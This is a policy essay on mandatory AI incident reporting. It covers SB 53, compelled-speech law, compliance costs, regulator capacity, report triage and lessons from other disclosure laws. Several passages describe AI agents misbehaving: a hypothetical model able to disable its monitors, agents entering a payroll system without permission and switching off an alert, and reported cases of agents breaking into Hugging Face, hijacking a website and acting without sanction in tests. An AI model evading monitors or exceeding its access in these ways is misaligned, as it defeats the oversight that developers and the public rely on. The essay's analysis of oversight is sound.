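A government office that holds every developer's most alarming test results is an obvious target for hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into the online tool that American chemical plants used to send the federal cybersecurity agency their security plans and assessments of their own weak points. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied any data, but it could not rule out that they had seen the plans and assessments.

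Foreign spies presumably target the developers already, so the relevant risk is the one that government copies add. Suppose each office that holds a report has a 3% chance of a serious breach in a year. The added risk is 3% if one office has the report and about 17% if six do, assuming breaches are independent (1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 0.167). This is a good reason to keep one full copy and tell other agencies only that it exists and what it concerns.

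Regulators can also avoid collecting the most dangerous details. An official needs to know that Merrick's model found a way into a bank's network, how often it succeeded and what Merrick has done about it. The working attack code can stay at Merrick, where an inspector can examine it. SB 53 already allows only staff with "a specific need to know" to see reports on internal use. The objection is a reason to design the system carefully, but with those precautions it doesn't justify leaving officials uninformed.

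### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, including disclosure, as well as its power to suppress speech. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law often decides the case.

| Standard | When courts use it for disclosures | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient review (*Zauderer*, 1985) | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
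| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going much further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny (*Riley*, 1988) | Most other compelled messages | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

In *Riley*, the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised reached charities. The Court added that the state could require fundraisers to file the same figures with officials and then publish them itself. That distinction helps the legal case for reporting duties, because Merrick would be sending facts to a government office rather than delivering the state's message to its customers.

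The Ninth Circuit relied on this distinction in the Oregon case. It saw "several compelling reasons" not to presume that strict scrutiny applies to a requirement to report to government, unless the report must include a political or ideological statement. It treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea would have struck down the duty to explain price rises, but not the duty to report the prices.

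A reporting requirement can face strict scrutiny even if the reports stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court applied that standard to a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the state would keep the assessments confidential.

A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reporting on 9 November 2026 gives the best indication yet of which AI reporting requirements would survive a First Amendment challenge. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court allowed California to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the court found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment. The first was to report emissions by suppliers and customers,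 which companies would often have to estimate. The second was to publish an assessment of climate-related financial risks, which called for predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

Merrick's training compute and test scores look like the emissions a company can measure for itself. A duty to describe everyone who builds on its model, however indirectly, looks more like the duty to report suppliers' emissions, so it is safer to ask each company only about its direct suppliers and customers. Risk assessments are the most exposed to legal challenge. California could reply that SB 53 asks only for summaries of assessments that a developer makes under its own framework, and that whether a model can help build a weapon is a technical matter. But a summary of the risks from internal use is also harder to defend because the Oregon ruling stressed that the drugs were on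 sale, and a model that only Merrick's staff use is not part of any commercial transaction.

Evidence of benefit also matters here. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court in the climate case credited studies showing that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. There are no comparable studies of AI reporting because the laws are too new. The climate ruling is preliminary, and the judges were divided.

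The Supreme Court may change all of this. The drug companies have asked it to hear the Oregon case, and SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* lists the level of scrutiny for government reporting requirements as the first issue. In a supporting brief, xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech should usually face strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle". In June the justices asked the federal government for its view, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. The government has reason to be careful in its answer, because tax returns, company accounts and accident reports are also compulsory, and applying strict scrutiny to all of them would threaten much of what federal agencies do.

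xAI's own appeal raises the same issue for AI. California told the appeals court in July that AB 2013 regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked the court on 18 November to reverse Bernal's ruling, and that there was no decision ten days later. If xAI wins on its broadest argument, SB 53 and New York's law would be vulnerable. The EU's rules would not, since the First Amendment does not apply there.

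### The cost of compliance

Official estimates are a poor guide to what a foundation model developer would pay to comply. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance for a typical €170,000 high-risk system at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. But these figures were for products such as recruitment software, and the Commission calculated them before legislators added rules for foundation models.

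Suppose Merrick needs ten full-time staff for all its reports, at $300,000 each including overheads. The $3 million total is 0.015% of its $20 billion revenue. The same amount would be 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Even without a reporting requirement, a careful developer would do much of the underlying work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities.

If ten developers each spent $3 million a year on reporting, the total cost would be $30 million. Reporting would cover that cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by three percentage points, or of a $30 billion disaster by a tenth of a point. The first reduction is a lot to expect from reporting, but the second seems plausible if officials act on the reports. This estimate leaves out the benefit of better enforcement of existing laws and the cost of leaks or lawsuits. The case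 for mandatory reporting therefore looks sound for a short list of facts that officials can use, but doubtful for a very long one.

### Duplicate duties and federal pre-emption

Merrick might have to report one serious incident to four offices in three states and to the EU's AI Office, on different deadlines. The reports would cover largely the same facts, though the forms differ. Because the three state laws share a template, Merrick could write one report by the shortest deadline and send it to all five offices. SB 53 also reduces duplication slightly by letting developers include their transparency reports in larger documents, such as system cards, and by barring cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

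A larger remedy is federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such move, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is slightly too broad, since an agency can override state law where Congress has given it the power. But it is doubtful that Congress has given the commission power over AI models.

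Congress could decide whether federal law overrides state AI laws, but it has not. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and unions and consumer advocates also objected. Democrats have since won both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

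SB 53 contains a better way to combine the two. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to meet that standard, it breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard becomes too weak. Merrick would have one set of rules, and the federal government could not lower California's standard just by writing a weaker one.

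The arrangement covers only incident reports, so Merrick would still have to give California its safety framework and its summaries of internal risks. However, the federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so the state could stop learning about incidents that developers must now report to it under state law. A condition that the federal agency forward a copy of each report to California would fix this.

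### Whether reporting entrenches large companies

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies. In the example above, the company with $500 million in revenue pays forty times as large a share of its revenue as Merrick. There is evidence that this can make a market more concentrated. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week of the EU's data protection law taking effect in 2018, websites had cut their use of web technology suppliers, such as providers of advertising and analytics tools, by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%.

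That law restricted what companies could do with data, which is a much heavier burden than filing a report. The American AI laws also exempt small companies from most duties, and a start-up's main disadvantage against OpenAI or Google is access to chips. The objection would become serious if legislators extended the full set of duties to small developers, or if reporting turned into a licence that officials could delay.

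Who can read the reports also affects competition. Published test results, unlike confidential reports, help a small company choose which model to build on and may show a new developer which safety methods work. When large companies ask for secrecy to protect themselves from competitors, that secrecy can also make it harder for smaller and newer companies to compete.

### What secrecy can hide

Confidential reporting is also risky, because a regulator and a company can settle a serious matter between themselves. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration calculated that the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second one crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The public learned of the calculation that December, at a congressional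 hearing. Until then, passengers and airlines could not judge whether the risk was acceptable or whether the regulator was doing its job.

The same could happen if Merrick told a regulator that its new model could disable its monitors, and the regulator quietly accepted a promise to fix it by the autumn. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues that large technology companies control access to information about how their systems work and how those systems affect public debate. A confidential report gives the regulator that information too, but the public still has to trust those who hold it.

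Regulators can make their conduct public without revealing trade secrets. They could publish a log of which company filed what kind of report and when, and what the regulator did in response. They could also publish how many requests for secrecy they granted and refused. A legislative committee or an independent reviewer with security clearance could read a sample of the full reports and say publicly whether the regulator had acted reasonably. Regulators should withhold the log entry for a notice of a training run until the model is released.

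California's plans fall well short of this. Its annual incident report will contain only anonymised totals, and will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the previous report. If the office falls behind on its reviews, the public figures will omit the incidents it hasn't reached.

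## What regulators can do with the reports

The fifth premise of the case for mandatory reporting is that regulators can act on what they receive. The Bernard Madoff fraud gives some reason to doubt this. Between 1992 and 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantive complaints about Madoff, an investment manager, including detailed explanations of why his profits were implausible. The commission could demand records and opened several inquiries, but its staff never checked with an independent party whether his trades had taken place, and the fraud continued until he confessed.

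### From a report to a decision

Suppose Merrick reports that during a test its agents got into a payroll system they had no permission to use, and switched off an alert. Five things have to happen before the report makes anyone safer:

1. The report reaches an official who is on duty and knows what it is.
2. The official judges how urgent it is compared with everything else that has arrived.
3. A specialist works out what it means, for example whether the agents switched off the alert by accident or to avoid being caught, and whether the version on sale could do the same.
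4. Somebody with authority decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Merrick changes something, because the authority orders it to or persuades it.

If each of the five stages works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a report gets through all of them 59% of the time (0.9^5). If the fourth stage works only 20% of the time because officials have no agreed standard for what is acceptable, the figure falls to 13%. Hiring more people to sort incoming reports would barely raise it, so each authority needs to know which stage is its weakest.

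### Four authorities and their powers

| Authority | People and money | Can it examine a model? | What it can make a developer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Yes | The Commission can require changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines |
| California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | No published figure for AI reports | No | Nothing directly; the attorney general can sue |
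| New York's Department of Financial Services | A new AI office, with developers sharing the cost | Not under its reporting rules | Register; the attorney general can sue over other breaches |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical specialists and about £66 million a year in 2025 | With the developer's consent | Nothing |

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the four, but far fewer than 125 people are available to read model reports because its staff also work on research, robotics and industrial policy. It began using those powers in August, when it sent developers formal questions, and it reportedly plans investigations for December.

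Cal OES coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, and its warning centre is staffed day and night, so it can receive urgent reports at any hour. It is less equipped to understand them, though it has begun to hire people who can. Regulators are recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies they regulate. Ziosi and colleagues note that one person who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's November report about SB 53 has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

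New York chose a financial regulator that already knows how to follow up on late reports and question vague ones. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that AI developers will face from January.

Britain has the opposite problem from California. In a July 2026 report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms are identified.

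Events later that month illustrated the finding. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs with agents that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It identified no harm outside the tests. Officials had gathered and understood this evidence themselves, so the first three stages had worked. But no British authority could have made either developer change its model as a result. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation.

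One argument for keeping testers separate from enforcers is that developers may show an adviser more than they would show a regulator, just as pilots are candid with NASA because it cannot punish them. That benefit would shrink if the AI Security Institute passed everything it found to a new regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal still looks right on balance, because a regulator that could compel access would depend much less on candour. The AI Security Institute and the regulator could stay separate, with the former required to refer only serious dangers.

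What regulators can do with the reports depends on their funding as well as their legal powers. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, and give it what LawAI calls a "quasi-regulatory" role. Some of that money would have to pay for computing. An evaluator who used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher would cost about $600,000 a year at list prices, excluding salary. Twenty such evaluators would cost $12 million a year, which is manageable for a federal centre but a lot for a state emergency office.

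### Sorting 1,000 reports

Few developers are above the current thresholds, so the volume of reports is still small. If ten companies each sent California a summary of internal risks every quarter, two or three specialists could read all 40 summaries in a year. Sorting the reports becomes a problem if legislators broaden the definition of an incident or the range of companies that must report.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for doing both and notes that developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, and no frontier developer would have had to report it.

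Suppose a broader law brings in 1,000 reports a year, 10 of them serious. A quick first check by an official or software catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 50 | About 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 940 | About 941 |

The filter is fairly accurate, but only 9 of the 59 reports it flags are serious, or about 15%. It is still well worth having. If a specialist needs two days to examine a report, the 59 would take 118 days, or about half of one person's working year, while all 1,000 would take nine people about a year.

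The number of false alarms has the largest effect on the workload. If a better form cut the share of ordinary reports that the filter wrongly flags from 5% to 2%, specialists would have 29 reports to examine instead of 59, and almost a third would be serious. This is a good reason for a standard format, in which Merrick could answer a few fixed questions before writing anything in its own words: whether the model got into a system without permission, whether this is still happening, whether the model hid what it did, and whether the same model is on sale. Software could sort the answers within seconds. California asks for a short description, so whoever reads it has to find these answers and sort the reports themselves.

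Companies will learn which answers to fixed questions attract attention, so the office should also examine some unflagged reports at random. This would help it spot companies that habitually play incidents down, but it would be unlikely to find a single serious report that the filter missed. A random check of 100 unflagged reports would have only an 11% chance of including that report.

Reporting fatigue affects readers as well as companies. A specialist who finds that five flags in six are false alarms may start to dismiss them quickly. If the specialist dismissed a third of the serious reports among them, the office would act on 6 of the original 10. Airport X-ray machines occasionally show screeners a fake image of a weapon, which keeps them alert and measures how many of the fakes they miss. A regulator could do the same by adding invented reports to its own queue.

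For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues advised California to begin with a narrow set of harms and widen it after reviewing the reports it received. They warned that overly inclusive criteria had sometimes left reporting systems "drowning signal in noise", and cited an estimate that a federal system for mandatory cyber incident reports would cost its agency billions of dollars over ten years. But that system covers companies across many industries, while the AI laws cover only a handful of companies. California started even more narrowly than they advised, with a definition that may have caught nothing in its first year. The state can't learn which reports matter if it receives none, and it has plenty of room to widen the definition before noise becomes its main problem.

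### What other disclosure laws achieved

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the best-known success among American disclosure laws. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but it doesn't limit the releases. The government publishes the figures by chemical and by factory.

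When the first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory came out in 1989, the companies in them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, according to a study by the economist James Hamilton. Reported releases of the chemicals that the inventory had covered from the start fell by almost half over the following decade.

It is harder to say how much of that fall was real. Factories mostly estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and other pollution laws were becoming stricter at the same time. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton later compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings. A factory can also stop reporting a chemical once its use falls just below the reporting threshold, which removes its remaining releases from the total. Lori Bennear estimated that this could explain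 up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

Both problems could recur with AI. If Merrick's next model was trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, the model would disappear from the state reports without being any safer. And if Merrick reported fewer incidents, officials would need an independent check, such as their own tests, to know whether its models had improved.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares 18 disclosure policies, including the inventory, and distinguishes policies that have an effect from those that are effective. Food labels that led shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat would have an effect, but they would not reduce heart disease. To be effective, a policy has to change what readers do, and companies have to respond in a way that serves the law's purpose.

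Researchers have found that people use new information when it helps them get something they want, fits the way they already make decisions and is easy to understand. Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows meet all three conditions well, but safety sheets about workplace chemicals meet them poorly. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the information on the sheets, and many could neither change jobs easily nor persuade their managers to use different chemicals.

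Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider were more pessimistic in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argued that mandated disclosure usually fails because ordinary people must make unfamiliar and complicated decisions using documents they do not read or cannot follow. Legislators keep adding disclosure requirements because each one seems inexpensive and almost nobody objects.

Most of this research concerns the public, and some of it does not apply to reports for experts. An AI specialist can follow a test report that would baffle a customer, and reading it is part of the job. But specialists also have a growing number of reports to read, and the reports have to fit the decisions they make. A summary that arrives after a model's release is of little help to someone deciding whether the release was safe. Cal OES, like the worker with the safety sheet, may understand the danger perfectly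 and still be unable to do anything about it except tell somebody else.

Fung and colleagues also found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken than to improve over time. Those that grew stronger had organised groups of readers who wanted the information. Confidential reports have no such group, since only officials can read them. If an AI office stopped reading Merrick's summaries, or Merrick gradually put less in them, nobody outside would notice. This is another reason to publish a log of what the regulator did with each report.

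State governments have a poor record even with reports they must write themselves. In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) searched state laws for requirements that agencies report, typically to legislators or the governor. The number of these requirements in California grew by about 400% between 2000 and 2025, and agencies may never have filed around 30% of the recurring reports. Some states' reports had only five downloads a year, and a report's cost had no sensible relation to how many people read it. One report took 3,500 staff hours and more than $870,000 to produce.

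These reports differ from those that companies send to agencies, and a company has more to fear from missing a deadline than an agency does. The findings are still a warning about what happens when legislators ask for information without deciding who will use it. Cal OES's yearly report on AI incidents will add one more report to California's list. Ho and colleagues do not conclude that reporting is bad in general, and they cite the monthly federal jobs report as one that policymakers rely on. They recommend weighing the burden of each report against its use. AI laws could do this by requiring a review of every item after two or three years and dropping those that had informed no decision.

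### California as a test of learning

One argument for starting with reports is that they show a government which rules it needs, which helps it escape the evidence dilemma. California has now gone from requiring reports to considering further rules. Its expert group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 became law that September and took effect in January 2026. After a summer of alarming incidents, a state report proposed in November that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and that officials should be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Legislators introduced 21 AI measures on 7 December, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

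That is quick by the standards of most regulation. It is much less clear that reports under SB 53 had anything to do with it. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued in September, refers to "revelations" that people had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI products and that agents had worked to defeat companies' security. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, likewise attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents. This is how the main facts about those incidents came out:

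| What officials learned | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | The victim's public announcement |
| OpenAI's agents had done it | OpenAI's own disclosure |
| About 700 agents had joined in | METR and Redwood Research, with OpenAI's permission |
| OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website | Reuters |
| Other companies had had similar incidents | The companies, which looked for them after the first case |
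| OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control in testing | The state's investigation, according to its lawsuit |

None of these facts is known to have come from a mandatory report to Cal OES. On the fifth, Matias and Zhang note that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed the incidents at other firms. Those firms apparently looked for them only after another company's embarrassment gave them a reason to.

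Mandatory reports may have shaped the November report's recommendations in ways that outsiders cannot see. Cal OES receives confidential summaries of internal risks, and the Governor of California says that the agency behind the November report consulted Cal OES. The state could settle the question by saying whether any of the recommendations drew on those summaries, without revealing their contents.

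So far, California has learned much more from SB 53 about how to write a reporting law than it has learned about AI from the reports. The law defines a reportable incident, so a Cal OES official could tell a hearing in August that the year's most serious known case did not meet the definition. That made the flaw obvious. Without SB 53, legislators would have had to start from nothing, but now they have a specific flaw to correct, which AB 1 would address directly.

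Europe may have done slightly better. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office as well as to the public, and that the AI Act lets European officials share such information with American ones. It also warns that the duty to report has important limits, so the disclosure may have been voluntary. A report would have been most useful in May, when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity.

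### Whether reporting takes the place of rules

A more serious criticism is that reporting laws let politicians appear to act without restricting what companies do. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute examines three California laws that rely on disclosure and describes two of them as "explicit retreats from stricter regulation". SB 53 fits that description, since the vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

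John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends that choice in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is convincing for rules about methods, since a law that named particular tests in 2024 would be out of date by now, but it is weaker for rules about results. Legislators can require a company to be able to shut down its model, or to keep agents being tested away from other people's computers, without knowing what next year's models will look like.

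Ziosi and colleagues take a middle position. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence but write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They think California still needs better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. They also consider how incident reports are sorted to be one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. Their close study of the law gives their judgement weight, but it is not wholly independent. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 expert report that first recommended the approach, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led that report and also worked on this analysis.

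Whether SB 53 displaced stricter rules depends on what would have happened without it. SB 1047 had already been vetoed, so the likely alternative in 2025 was no law. SB 53 also hasn't stopped California from considering stricter rules since. Within a year of its taking effect, the governor who vetoed SB 1047 was proposing parts of that bill again, but it took a series of frightening incidents to prompt this. Without those incidents, legislators might have treated SB 53 as enough, and the companies would have had no reason to tell them otherwise.

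Legislators can therefore best address the critics' worry through the design of the law. Bommasani and colleagues, who discuss the same charge as "transparency washing", recommend a concrete plan for how officials will analyse reports and base decisions on them. If a statute contained such a plan, then when Merrick reported that its agents had got into the payroll system, the regulator would have ten days to decide, in writing, whether to demand more information, order a change or do nothing. If it did nothing, it would have to give a reason that a legislative committee could read. A second report of the same kind within a year would automatically bring in outside evaluators at Merrick's expense. Legislators could write these rules without predicting what future models can do, and the rules would make a report difficult to ignore.
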